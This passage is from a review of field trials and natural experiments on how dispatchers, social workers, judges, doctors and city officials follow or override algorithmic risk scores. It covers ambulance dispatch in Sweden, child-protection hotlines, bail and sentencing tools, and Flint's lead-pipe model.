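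Dispatchers had instructions to leave a situation out of the trial when distance or conditions at the scene would settle the choice, such as when one patient was lying outdoors in the cold. This removed some of the private information that might justify an override and left mostly what the nurses had heard on the phone, so overrides may look worse in the trial than they would in ordinary work.

The researchers judged each decision by the National Early Warning Score, a standard score that hospitals calculate from vital signs such as pulse, temperature and consciousness. A decision counted as right if the first ambulance went to the patient with the highest score, or to one who tied for it. The crews who took the measurements didn't know which group the patient was in. The researchers didn't assess the model on the outcomes it had learned to predict, such as hospital admission, but they had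 weighted those outcomes so that its risk score would behave much like the early warning score.

| | Risk scores hidden | Mark shown |
|---|---|---|
| Situations | 585 | 660 |
| Sickest patient sent the first ambulance | 62.5% | 68.3% |
| Patient with the highest risk score sent the first ambulance | 54.0% | 80.9% |
| Median time from entering the trial to sending the ambulance | 202 seconds | 96 seconds |

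The task was clearly hard. Choosing at random would have been right 55.7% of the time, and dispatchers and nurses beat that by only about 7 percentage points without the mark and nearly 13 with it. Dispatchers also decided faster with the mark, though the trial doesn't show whether they hesitated less or discussed the patients less.

### What the hidden scores add

Dispatchers who saw the model's scores chose the same patient as the model 80.9% of the time, compared with 54.0% for dispatchers who couldn't see them. Showing the scores therefore raised agreement by 26.9 percentage points, and the 80.9% adherence rate alone overstates how much dispatchers depended on the model. A service that shows the scores to everyone can't calculate this effect, because it has no record of what its staff would have done without them.

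The hidden scores also allow an estimate of how often people gave way when they would have disagreed:

share of disagreements changed = (match when shown − match when hidden) ÷ (100% − match when hidden)

For MADLAD, this is 26.9 ÷ 46.0, or 58%. It resembles the switch fraction from laboratory experiments, but dispatchers did not have to record a first judgement. The calculation assumes that seeing the mark never led a dispatcher to reject a patient she would otherwise have chosen.

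The mark changed about 27% of decisions but made only about 6% more of them right, so many of the changes must have replaced a right choice with a wrong one or, in the case of ties, with another right one. This isn't surprising, because the model was right only 72.2% of the time. Spangler and colleagues could calculate that figure because they had vital signs, or statistical estimates of them, for the patients who waited as well as those who went first. They also estimate that dispatchers would have been right 72.2% of the time if they had always followed the mark, compared with the 68.3% they achieved by following it most of the time.

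Dispatchers overrode the mark in about 126 of the 660 situations. If every situation had involved two patients, one sicker than the other, about 50 overrides would have corrected a wrong mark and 76 would have replaced a right one. Dispatchers would have followed about 84% of the right marks and 73% of the wrong ones. The real figures will differ somewhat, since some situations involved three or more patients and some patients tied in severity. Dispatchers seem to have had some ability to tell right marks from wrong ones, but not enough for their overrides to improve the choices overall.

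It is harder to say how much of this was over-reliance, because the vital signs that proved a mark wrong came only when the crew arrived. The researchers would have to review the calls to see whether a nurse had heard something that pointed to the other patient.

### A confidence marker that made no difference

The colour of each mark showed its confidence level, which should have helped dispatchers decide when to override it. Red (high-confidence) marks were right 78.5% of the time and orange (low-confidence) marks 67.4%. But dispatchers followed 81.7% of the red marks and 80.3% of the orange ones, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

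Spangler and colleagues also calculated that dispatchers would have been right 71.8% of the time if they had followed every red mark and kept their own decisions on the orange ones. That is almost as often as with full adherence, so nearly all the loss from overrides came from overriding red marks. On orange marks, where the model's prediction was uncertain, dispatchers who overrode the model did about as well as it would have.

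The trial doesn't show why the colour had so little influence. Red and orange both look like warnings, and a busy dispatcher might read red as "very ill" instead of "the model is confident". A version with the words "fairly sure" and "close call" would be easy to test. Alternatively, dispatchers may have understood the colours but overridden the mark when a nurse felt strongly about a patient, whatever the model's confidence.

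### How firm the Swedish result is

The main result is barely statistically significant (p = 0.047), and the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 1.00 (no effect) to 1.63. The researchers filled in missing vital signs using a statistical procedure that involves random draws. They report that repeating the draws can move the result to either side of the significance threshold. The evidence for an effect on adherence is much stronger than the evidence for an effect on accuracy.

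The researchers had planned to include 1,500 situations but stopped at 1,245 because the trial had to go into a doctoral thesis. That is less worrying than stopping because the results look good, but it left too few cases to settle the main question.

Some dispatchers may also have tried to get round the randomisation. Before exclusions, 969 situations were in the group with the mark and 876 in the group without, a larger imbalance than chance would normally produce. In 350 cases, the dispatcher compared the same patients again before sending anyone an ambulance, and 200 of these had started in the group without the mark. The software gave the same patients the same assignment each time, but dispatchers could get a new draw by adding another patient. The researchers think bias is unlikely because they excluded most such cases and the patients in the two groups were similar in age and sex.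 If dispatchers repeated comparisons in the hope of seeing a mark, they weren't averse to the algorithm.

The trial ran for nearly four years, much longer than any of the display experiments described earlier. The odds that a dispatcher followed the mark fell by about 2% a month, which would take adherence from 81% to about 77% over a year, but chance could explain the fall. The trial didn't measure whether sending the ambulance to a different patient improved anyone's health.

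### An alarm during the call

Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, tested software in Copenhagen that analysed each emergency call live and estimated every second how likely it was that the patient's heart had stopped. When the estimate passed a threshold, the server randomly either displayed an alert on the dispatcher's main screen or suppressed it. A dispatcher who followed the alert had to send an ambulance and a vehicle with a physician at once.

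When the alert was correct, dispatchers recognised 93.1% of cardiac arrests with it (296 of 318) and 90.5% without it (304 of 336), taking about 1.7 minutes in both groups. Dispatchers who saw an alert recognised the arrest an average of 20 seconds after it appeared. When the server suppressed the alert, they recognised the arrest 22 seconds after it would have appeared. The 20-second interval is therefore not evidence that dispatchers were responding to the alert.

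Blomberg and colleagues conclude that dispatchers didn't comply with the alerts. This is plausible but not certain, because the trial had little room to show an effect. They designed it to detect a 10-point improvement, but dispatchers without alerts already recognised 90.5% of the arrests, so even perfect recognition would have added only 9.5 points. The observed difference was 2.6 points, about a quarter of that, and with so few missed arrests the data are compatible with anything from a fall of about 2 points to a rise of about 7.

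The high starting rate is partly due to the trial's design. Across all the calls the software processed, dispatchers recognised 77.5% of cardiac arrests and the model recognised 85.0%. But the trial compared only calls in which the model had detected a real arrest. Trained dispatchers would tend to recognise those arrests too, which left the alert the least room to improve recognition.

The alerts were also wrong most of the time. Of the 2,581 calls assigned to show an alert, 2,122 (82%) involved no confirmed cardiac arrest. The researchers estimate that if dispatchers in both groups had seen and acted on every alert, they would have identified 54 more arrests and sent 1,519 more ambulances, or about 28 for each extra arrest. The extra ambulances may well be worth sending, because a person whose heart has stopped has only minutes to live without help. But after four false alarms, a dispatcher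 could still reasonably trust her own judgement of the call over a fifth alert.

The trial can't show whether the system caused omission errors. Only calls that triggered an alert entered the comparison, yet the model missed 15% of arrests. A dispatcher who had come to expect an alert might be slower to recognise an arrest when none appeared. To find out, the researchers would have had to switch the whole system on and off for randomly chosen shifts and compare the calls that triggered no alert.

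### A child-protection score that workers didn't follow

The child-protection trial is the most surprising of the group because decisions seem to have improved even though workers didn't move towards the model's ranking. Grimon and Mills (*Better Together?*, 2026) ran the trial in a large Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022. When someone reports a family to the county's hotline, a team of about five social workers usually discusses the report the next weekday morning. The team has to agree whether to send an investigator, and sends one in about 30% of cases.

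The trial covered 4,681 children. For a randomly chosen half of households, the team could look up a score from 1 to 20 for how likely each child was to enter foster care within two years. For the rest, the same screen showed no score. Teams didn't have to look at the score, but according to the notes they recorded it at least 73% of the time when it was available. The screen also displayed the probability behind the highest score, such as 14% for a score of 15 and 48% for a score of 20, but workers seem to have discussed only the score.

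The model used the family's past contact with child protection and other services but had no information about the new allegation. Workers knew this, and their training included examples in which the score should not decide the matter. For instance, a child with no history would get a low score, but state law requires an investigation if the caller clearly alleges sexual abuse.

Grimon and Mills then followed the children through statewide hospital records. Children whose teams could see the score had 21% fewer admissions with injuries, about 0.13 per child instead of 0.17, but the difference was not significant at the 5% level (p = 0.068). An index combining six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment was 0.05 standard deviations lower for these children (p = 0.046). They had named the six kinds of visit in advance, but not the index. All six were less frequent, though none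 of the differences was significant by itself.

These results are encouraging, but they don't establish the size of the benefit. The share of children in the worst 1% of the index fell from about 1.5% to 0.6%, a large and statistically clear change, but the researchers hadn't planned that test. An earlier draft of the analysis included 544 children whose cases went to overflow meetings where nobody consulted the tool. It also reported a highly significant reduction in disparities between groups of children, which turned out to be due to a software error.

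### Why the score could help without raising adherence

Teams with access to the score investigated no more families overall and no larger share of the high-scoring families, so measuring adherence would have shown no effect of the tool. But the children whom these teams did not investigate did better afterwards than the children whom teams without the score did not investigate. Since nobody had investigated either group, the difference suggests that teams with the score were better at recognising which children were safe. Investigators also found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited when the team had seen the score, compared with 6% when it hadn't.

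A high score isn't always a good reason for a visit. The team had to decide whether an investigation would help, and the tool predicted only how much danger a child was in. Of the children with a score of 20, 30% had already had an investigation in the previous year, and another investigation might add little.

Grimon and Mills think the score saved workers the effort of piecing together the family's history, so they could concentrate on what had changed. The discussion notes partly support this. Teams with the score were about 4 percentage points more likely to write about siblings or custody, and about 4 points more likely to use words such as "new", "prior" and "immediate". The improvement was concentrated in complicated cases, including those where teams expressed uncertainty in their notes.

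Workers could already look up nearly everything the model used, so the score, unlike the tenant's letter, added little new evidence. But a team has only minutes for each family, so a good summary of the file can still be useful.

The score may also have worked simply as a reminder, since the researchers can't rule out that seeing any number would have made teams think harder about the family's history. They have some evidence against the simplest version of this idea. A temporary fault prevented teams from seeing a score for 11% of the children assigned to the group with scores, and those children did no better than the control group. A stronger test would give some teams a short written summary of the family's history without a score.

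### The comparison with an algorithm acting alone

The trial had no group in which the county chose which families to investigate by score alone, because that would have been illegal. Grimon and Mills instead calculated how the children in the control group might have fared if the county had investigated the 30% with the highest scores.

When the workers' decision matched that rule, the researchers already knew the outcome. For children whom only the workers had investigated, the researchers assumed that cancelling the investigation would have done no harm. For children whom only the rule would have investigated, they assumed that an investigation would have reduced harm by the same amount for every child, but not below zero relevant hospital visits. They tried a range of amounts because they didn't know the right one.

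These assumptions favour the algorithm. They count a benefit for every investigation it would add but no loss for those it would cancel, though the cancelled ones presumably protected some children. Even so, the teams that used the score did slightly better than the algorithm alone would have done, unless an investigation is assumed to reduce harm by more than one standard deviation. With larger assumed benefits, the two did about equally well. For comparison, children who entered foster care during the trial had an index about half a standard deviation higher than the others.

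The teams' advantage is too small to distinguish from chance. The abstract's claim that people and algorithm together "would outperform" automation is therefore stronger than this calculation supports. The calculation is better evidence that automating the decision with this particular score would have brought no clear gain. A model that also used the new allegation might do better, but the calculation does not cover such a model.

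Some agencies require an investigation whenever the score is above a threshold. The researchers examined what such a rule would have added, using a second comparison that needs fewer assumptions. Among children with a score of 20 whom the team did not investigate, the later harm index was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average in the control group, but only about 0.1 above when teams could see the score. The teams had apparently learned to pick out the high-scoring children who needed a visit, so an automatic rule would mostly have added visits to children who didn't. However, this result is based on few children, and the difference between the groups is not quite significant (p = 0.070).

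### Scores that barely changed decisions

Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, tested whether it matters which of two similarly accurate models a service uses. Admissions officers at a selective American university saw a score from 1 to 10 beside each of 19,545 applications. The score came from one of two models, chosen at random for each applicant. The models were trained on past decisions from slightly different years, and they gave different scores to 14,305 applicants (73%).

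When the models disagreed, showing the higher score instead of the lower one raised the chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance. Lee and colleagues say their data rule out an effect of more than about one point. But only about 4% of these applicants were admitted, so a one-point effect would raise an applicant's chances by a quarter, from about 4% to about 5%. The trial shows that officers did not mechanically admit the applicants with the highest scores, but it does not rule out an effect large enough to matter to an applicant.

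The university presented the score as a rough guide to which applications deserved attention, and officers also had essays and recommendation letters to read. They may have ignored the score, or used it while recognising that a 6 and a 7 mean much the same. The experiment can't separate these explanations because every officer saw some score, and a third group that saw no score would have helped.

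In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers gave a judge a risk assessment for a random selection of bail hearings. The tool scored each arrested person's risk of missing court, committing a new crime or committing a violent one, and recommended release on a signed promise or cash bail. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports that the judge's decision matched the recommendation in 75.5% of cases when it was shown and 69.9% when it was hidden. The 5.6-point difference is larger than chance would normally produce, but seeing the recommendation didn't make the judge's decisions more accurate. Using preliminary data, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai and colleagues, 2020) had found little overall effect on the judge's decisions.

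Accuracy is hard to measure in this setting because of selective labels. If the judge imposes cash bail, nobody learns whether the person would have stayed out of trouble after release on a promise. Randomisation gets round this. The judge makes two kinds of error:

errors = people released on a promise who offend + people given cash bail who would not have offended

Nobody can directly count the people who were not released on a promise but would not have offended if they had been. Their number equals all arrested people who would not offend if released on a promise, minus those who were released that way and didn't offend. The first of these numbers is also unknown, but it should be the same share of cases with and without the recommendation, because cases were randomly assigned to the two groups. It therefore cancels out when the researchers subtract one error rate from the other, so they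 can measure how much the recommendation changed the judge's error rate without knowing the error rate itself.

Many of the judge's overrides were probably right. The tool tended to be harsher than the judge. In cases where the judge did not see its output, the tool recommended cash bail for 195 people whom the judge released on a promise, and release for only 89 on whom the judge imposed cash bail. Ben-Michael and colleagues estimate that following the tool every time would have produced more errors than the judge made, both for missed court dates and for violent crime.

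Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, review research on risk assessments in court and conclude that the assessments have had at most modest effects on judges. They also see no sign of over-reliance, but a small average effect is not enough to establish that, since a judge who rarely changes her mind could still change it on the wrong cases. The only randomised field trial they found was in Dane County, and Grimon and Mills note that it involved just one judge.

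The smallest effect was in an emergency department in Maastricht. ReachMD's *MARS-ED Trial* (2026) summarises a trial in which doctors saw a model's estimate of the risk of death within 31 days for 644 of 1,303 patients. If one patient who died and one who survived are picked at random, the model gives the higher risk to the one who died 84% of the time. The figure for the doctors' intuition was 73–76%, depending on the question they answered. The model's score changed one treatment plan. The researchers had planned to judge its clinical impact by how often it changed a plan, according to their protocol, *Machine learning for risk stratification in the emergency department (MARS-ED)*.

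Doctors saw the score only after they had examined the patient and made a preliminary plan. Similarly, the veterinary radiologists had to record a diagnosis first, and they hardly ever revised it afterwards. The score was higher or lower than the doctor expected for about half of the patients, so it often added new information. But a doctor can't work out which treatment to change from a higher risk of death alone, and she may already be doing everything she can for a patient who is likely to die.

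### Where scores change decisions

Hidden-score groups make it possible to compare three of these trials on the same scale.

| Trial | Match with the model, output hidden | Match, output shown | Share of disagreements changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish ambulances | 54.0% | 80.9% | 58% |
| Copenhagen cardiac arrests (correct alerts only) | 90.5% | 93.1% | 27%, but chance could explain it |
| Dane County bail hearings | 69.9% | 75.5% | 19% |

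Model accuracy doesn't seem to explain the larger effect. The Maastricht model scored 84%, while the Swedish one scored between 58% and 75% on the same measure, depending on the outcome it was predicting. Yet the Swedish mark changed more than half of the decisions that would have gone against it, and the Maastricht score changed almost nothing.

The Swedish dispatchers were in an unusually good position to use advice. They had to send the ambulance to someone, and the mark pointed to one of the patients they were choosing between. Following it took no extra ambulances or work. They asked for the mark by pressing a button, and it appeared before they had committed to a choice. Their own information was also weak, since dispatchers without the mark did only a little better than chance.

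The other services lacked some or all of these conditions. The Maastricht doctors had already made a plan, and the score didn't suggest an alternative. Copenhagen's dispatchers had to commit two vehicles in response to an alarm that was usually false, while still listening to the caller. The judge and the admissions officers had a lot of other information. The restaurant inspectors had already named the places they wanted to visit, and the algorithms' suggestions competed for the same working hours.

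On this reading, staff use a score most when they have no firm view and it helps them choose between actions that are equally easy to take. A ranking would then have most influence in the middle of a priority list, where an inspector knows little about any of the sites, and less influence on sites she knows well. Whether this is good depends on how well the model performs on unfamiliar sites, where she is also least able to notice a mistake.

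Child protection fits this pattern less well. Those teams had plenty of other information, but the score still seems to have changed which families they investigated, though not by drawing them towards high scores. They knew that the score covered the family's past and the phone call covered the present, so they could see what was left for them to judge. The Swedish model, by contrast, used the notes from the call, so it was much harder for dispatchers to know whether the score already reflected what a nurse told them.

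The trials are few and differ in many ways at once, so any of these explanations could be wrong. The Swedish centres could easily test the one about timing by asking dispatchers, in a random half of situations, to choose a patient before the mark appears. If the dispatchers then changed their minds as rarely as the Maastricht doctors did, timing would be a large part of the explanation. If they still gave way to the mark in more than half of their disagreements with it, the difference would more likely come from the kind of choice they face.

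## Natural experiments: faulty scores, policy changes and abandoned models

In the trials described so far, researchers chose who would see a score. They could not reasonably have shown child-protection workers false scores for real families to test who would notice, but a software fault occasionally puts wrong scores on the screen. A new law or a change of contractor can also alter how people use a list. Such an event creates a natural experiment if it changes what staff see but not which cases they get, because researchers can then compare decisions made with and without it, much as they would in a trial.

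Few events meet that condition fully. Faults affect some kinds of case more than others, and new rules often arrive with other reforms. Researchers can allow for general trends by comparing two groups of cases:

effect = change among the cases the event affected − change among the cases it didn't

Suppose a new rule covers only reports of neglect. If the share investigated rises by 10 percentage points for those reports and by 4 for all others, the estimated effect of the rule is 6 points. This assumes that both shares would have changed by the same amount without the rule, and that the rule did not affect the other reports. The second assumption is doubtful when the number of investigators is fixed, because investigating more neglect reports leaves less time for the others.

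### Wrong scores on a child-welfare hotline

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced a risk score on its child-welfare hotline in August 2016. According to *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020), call workers had the caller's account and a county database with hundreds of facts about the family, such as criminal records and past child-welfare cases. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool condensed much of the database into a number from 1 to 20. One model predicted whether a child would be living away from home after an investigation, and another predicted whether someone would report the child again. The screen showed the highest score that either model gave any child in the family, without reasons. If a child's score for removal from home was 18 or more, the screen also marked the investigation as mandatory, but staff could still close the case with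 a supervisor's approval.

The order of work may have mattered too. According to *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022), a worker assessed the report and made a recommendation before running the tool. A supervisor then made the final decision with the score in view. The worker, like the doctors in Maastricht, had therefore taken a position before seeing the score, but the supervisor had not.

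The fault occurred because the tool's live database queries wrongly returned zeros for some facts, so a family with a long history could get a score calculated as if part of that history didn't exist. The county discovered and disclosed the problem. The researchers then obtained scores recalculated from the proper records and compared them with the ones workers had seen up to December 2017. Some scores differed because information about a family can change after the call. For example, the perpetrator may turn out not to be the person first named. Most of the displayed scores were right or nearly right.

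When the score was too low, workers often investigated anyway. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and around 30% of the rest. These investigations seem to have been worthwhile, since more than half of the underscored families investigated in this range later received services, compared with 15% of the others.

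Workers also followed mandatory flags less often when the flags were wrong. They investigated 66% of all flagged cases, but 57% of those flagged by mistake.

The fault is a fair test of over-reliance because the workers could have known about many of these errors. The database still held the correct history, so anyone who opened the family's records could see what the tool had missed. Many of the workers had also done the job before the tool existed and were used to reading those records themselves. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) found that less experienced workers' decisions were closer to the scores than those of senior colleagues who had worked without the tool. That doesn't prove that newer staff would catch fewer errors, but it is a reason not to assume they would catch as many.

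### What the fault can and can't show

The scoring errors were not random. In a later paper with the same main title, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, the same three researchers, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, analysed 10,946 reports from the period after the launch. They could partly predict the size of the error from the characteristics of the case, so families with wrong scores differed from families with right ones.

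Among cases that should have had the same score, the odds of an investigation were about 1.7 times as high when the displayed score was too low as when it was right, after allowing for the month, the worker and the type of allegation. These families may have been in more trouble than even the correct score indicated, which is a likelier explanation than a falsely low score making workers more worried. Once investigated, these families had about 2.8 times the odds of receiving services or having an old case reopened.

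This is good evidence that the workers didn't follow the screen blindly, but the low scores may still have influenced them. Suppose that, with correct scores, staff would have investigated 80% of these more troubled families and 55% of the others. If the low scores led staff to investigate only 70% of the more troubled families, that rate would still be well above 55%. The records would look much like Allegheny's, yet ten in every hundred of these families would have missed a visit because of the fault.

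The evidence on wrong flags is thinner, because the later paper found only 41 such cases. If the 57% in the first paper rests on a similar number, its margin of error is about 15 points either way, and the gap between 57% and 66% could easily be due to chance. The later paper also compares wrongly flagged cases with similar unflagged ones. The odds of an investigation were about 2.4 times as high with the wrong flag, and the families were less likely to need services afterwards. Neither result is significant at the strict 1% level the researchers had set, but together they are weak evidence of commission errors.

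The two comparisons are compatible, because workers may have trusted wrong flags less than right ones and still investigated some families only because of a flag. The procedure gave them a reason to follow flags. Workers needed a supervisor's approval to go against a flag, but not to recommend an investigation when they disagreed with an ordinary low score. The difference between the two kinds of error may therefore have been due more to this approval requirement than to what workers noticed.

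Workers resisted the errors even though they used the tool. After the launch, the share investigated rose from 65% to 77% among cases that qualified for a flag and fell from 61% to 49% among the rest. The 24-point difference between these changes probably counts the same shift twice, because the county had limited staff and some of the extra investigations of high-scoring families must have replaced investigations of others.

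### Racial gaps with and without the workers

Cheng and colleagues studied what would have happened at the same hotline if the tool had made the decisions. They calculated how many Black and white children the county would have investigated between August 2016 and May 2018 if it had investigated every report with a score of 15 or more.

| | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
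|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 52.5% | 41.2% | 11.3 points |
| Workers with the tool | 61.8% | 52.8% | 9.0 points |
| Tool alone (hypothetical) | 71% | 51% | 20 points |

The workers' overrides account for the difference between the last two rows. Of all the Black children reported, 22.3% had cases that the rule would have investigated but the workers closed, and another 13.1% had cases that the rule would have left alone but the workers investigated. The net result was a fall of about 9 points. For white children the two shares were 17.6% and 19.5%, a net rise of about 2. (The paper prints the last figure as 29.5%, but its own totals only add up with 19.5%.)

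The 20-point gap depends on how the hypothetical rule works. A cut-off of 15 produces the second-largest gap of any cut-off from 10 to 20, though the workers' gap was smaller than the rule's at every cut-off in that range. The rule would also have led to investigations of about 62% of children, compared with 58% under the workers' decisions. Fogliato and colleagues instead held the number of investigations constant and used the scores that workers had seen. On that basis, following the tool alone would have led to investigations of 66% of reports involving Black children and 51% of the others, a gap of 15 points.

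After the county sent Cheng and colleagues updated data in April 2022, *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) reported that the main findings held. The research group's website summary, *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (GroupLens, 2022), gives 68% and 50% for the tool alone, a gap of 18 points. The tool alone would probably have produced a gap of 15 to 20 points, compared with about 9 for the workers.

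No county has proposed to run its hotline this way, and Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, call the comparison "purely theoretical". They think the useful question is whether workers with the tool do better than workers without it. Using reports from 2010 to 2020, they estimate that the tool narrowed the gap in investigations, initially 11 points, by 3.3 points. They also find a narrower gap in removals from home. For that analysis, the comparison group was reports that state law requires the county to investigate whatever the score. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan helped develop the tool, so an independent check of these results would be valuable.

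Fogliato and colleagues found that the gap was about 9 points both before and after the launch. The fault might explain why their result differs from that of Rittenhouse and colleagues, who find the effect mostly among high-risk reports, which the tool sends to investigation by default. This default would narrow the gap if workers had previously been more willing to close high-scoring cases when the child was white. But Fogliato and colleagues' data end in 2017, and during the fault the mandatory flag was often missing from cases that qualified for it. Rittenhouse and colleagues could test this explanation by estimating the effect separately for the months before and after the repair.

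A smaller gap doesn't by itself mean better decisions, because the children in the two groups may face different risks. Cheng and colleagues found that the tool predicted the outcomes it was trained on better than the workers did. The workers also considered things it didn't predict, such as whether a child was in immediate danger.

### A score that only the morning teams could see

A limit in a case-management system created another natural experiment in a large county in the western United States. Screening teams there met in the morning and the afternoon, but the system could display the risk score only in the morning. In *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, Haim and Vaithianathan (2026) use this difference and about 130,000 records from 2020 to 2023 to estimate the score's effect. They report that the score slightly reduced investigations of low-risk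 children and that its effects faded over time.

This set-up is weaker than the Colorado trial, in which Grimon and Mills randomly chose the households whose scores teams could see, because time of day isn't random. After the launch, morning teams sent 48% of reports for a response and afternoon teams 37%, although the average risk score was the same. Morning teams also saw fewer reports from medical staff and fewer about parents' drug use.

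The obvious check is whether morning teams already sent more cases forward before the score was introduced. Haim and Vaithianathan can't do this because the earlier records don't reliably show which session handled a report, so they adjust for the supervisor, the date and the type of case instead. They also contradict themselves on the main result, attributing a rise in low-risk investigations to the tool in one passage but reporting a fall in the abstract. The paper is weak evidence about the direction of the effect, and not much better evidence that the effect faded.

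### Which judges gain by overriding

Courts keep detailed records of overrides, and many have used risk scores for years. Their data also have the problem of selective labels, which the Dane County researchers avoided by randomising. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang avoided it in a different way in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, a study of bail decisions made with an algorithm's recommendation.

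Their method compares strict and lenient judges, who see similar defendants if courts allocate cases more or less at random. Suppose that, among people with the same score, a strict judge releases 60% and a lenient one 90%. The lenient judge's results then show much about the kind of people the strict judge detained. The researchers can follow the trend from the strictest judges to the most lenient to estimate how often everyone with that score would have offended or missed court if released.

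Researchers can then estimate how a judge would have done by releasing the same number of people strictly in order of their scores. Suppose she releases 70 of 100 people, and 14 of them offend or miss court. If the 70 with the lowest scores would have produced only 11 such failures, her overrides led to three more. The estimate is least certain for people whom nearly every judge detains, because few of them are released and there are few outcomes to observe.

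Angelova and her colleagues found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness. These judges seem to have made more use of relevant private information and reacted less strongly to striking events.

In their review, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi make a similar distinction between what a judge knows and what merely catches her attention. A gang tattoo may be informative and missing from the tool's data. A defendant's manner in court is also missing, but it may be a poor predictor of whether he will return to court. Both can feel like private information to the judge. An inspector who notices a tenant's letter and a rude owner could have the same difficulty telling what is informative.

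A department that wanted to let only its best overriders depart from the list would struggle to identify them. Suppose an inspector's own picks have a 40% chance of being hazardous, while the listed sites she drops have a 30% chance. After 20 swaps, her observed hit rate could easily be anywhere from 20% to 60%. A court can observe hundreds of decisions by each judge, but few inspectors would override a list that often.

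### Defaults in Kentucky, sentencing in Virginia

In 2011, Kentucky made release without cash bail the default for defendants with a low or moderate risk score. Judges could override the default if they gave a reason. According to Fogliato and colleagues' summary of *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (Albright, 2019), the racial gap in detention then grew because judges in whiter counties followed the recommendations more often, and because judges overrode the lenient default more often for Black defendants than for white ones. Overrides therefore widened the gap in Kentucky, whereas in Allegheny they made it smaller than it would have been under the tool alone.

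The first of these reasons can produce a gap even if every judge treats all defendants alike. Suppose two counties have 1,000 low-risk defendants each. In one, 90% are white and judges follow the default 80% of the time. In the other, half are white and judges follow it half the time. Across both counties, 69% of white defendants and 55% of Black defendants get the default. An inspection service could have the same problem if its district offices differed in how closely they followed the list, and an overall adherence rate wouldn't reveal it.

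In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright again studied Kentucky, comparing cases with and without a recommendation. Lenient recommendations made lenient decisions more common. She attributes this to the cover a recommendation gives judges, who can point to it if someone they release commits a crime. This is some of the best field evidence for the theory that people follow recommendations to avoid blame, although it concerns elected judges, whose mistakes newspapers may report.

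Virginia began giving judges risk scores at sentencing in the early 2000s, partly to identify people convicted of non-violent crimes who could safely avoid prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that the scores led judges to give longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores. They found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges appeared to use the scores less over the years.

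Part of the reason was that the score counts youth as a sign of risk, because young people reoffend more often, while judges have long treated it as a reason for leniency, because young people are less to blame for what they do. A judge who overrides a young man's high score may agree entirely with the prediction, in which case a researcher who graded her only on reoffending would wrongly record an error of prediction. The score is also less useful to judges if they set aside one of its most informative inputs, which might help explain why they came to use it less.

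In Maryland courts, people sometimes miscalculated the sentence that the state's guidelines recommended. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study of these mistakes by Bushway, Owens and Piehl (2012), who found that judges tended to follow recommendations that were mistakenly low for violent offences but to discount those that were mistakenly high. No machine was involved, so this isn't strictly automation bias, but it shows that measuring over-reliance with errors in only one direction can mislead.

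These courtroom results apply only partly to field work, because a judge sees every defendant, has no quota to fill and has aims, such as punishment, that an inspector doesn't share. The finding that overriding the algorithm improves some people's decisions and worsens others' seems likely to apply more widely, but the 90% figure comes from one group of judges and one algorithm.

The method may apply to other settings better than the numerical results do. If a department gave inspectors similar districts but different numbers of visits, those with more visits would get further down the priority list. Their results would show what the others were missing below the capacity cut-off, just as lenient judges' decisions show what would have happened to people whom strict judges detain.

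### Flint drops its list and takes it back

After lead contaminated the drinking water in Flint, Michigan, the city had to find and replace the hazardous pipes that connected homes to the mains. It had poor records of which homes had them, and the sure way to find out was to dig. *ActiveRemediation* (Abernethy et al., 2018) describes a model that estimated each home's chance of having a hazardous pipe and updated the estimates as crews reported what they found.

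*How a Feel-Good AI Story Went Wrong in Flint* (Madrigal, The Atlantic, 2019) reports the city's results. In 2017, while the city was using the model, crews checked 8,833 homes and replaced pipes at 6,228, a hit rate of 70%. The next year a new contractor took over and the city stopped using the model to choose homes. By mid-December 2018, crews had checked another 10,531 properties and found pipes to replace at 1,567 of them, a hit rate of 15%.

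Abandoning the model appears to have caused the fall in the hit rate. The rate would also have fallen if crews had already replaced most of the lead pipes, but Madrigal's account gives good reason to doubt that they had. In a part of the city where the model predicted a lot of lead, crews dug at relatively few homes in 2018 and found lead nearly every time. They dug at many more homes in another area and hardly ever found any.

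A low hit rate also matters less if the city must eventually check every home. Officials had reason to work block by block, since residents who saw a crew dig up a neighbour's pipe wanted to know why nobody had checked theirs. On that view, a dig that found copper was still useful because it showed one household that its pipe was safe. But digging up safe pipes delayed replacement for families who were still drinking water from lead ones.

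In 2019, a settlement in a federal lawsuit required Flint to prioritize the homes most likely to have hazardous pipes, and the city went back to the model. Its developers say the hit rate then recovered, but they have since founded a company that sells such predictions to other cities, so the city's own excavation counts would be better evidence. A recovery would be strong evidence that the lead had not simply run out, but it could be due to the model, closer court supervision or both.

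In Flint, officials overrode the list as a whole. The crews presumably followed their dig schedule in both years, so their adherence rate would have looked excellent throughout.

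## Adherence records, workplace observation and investigations

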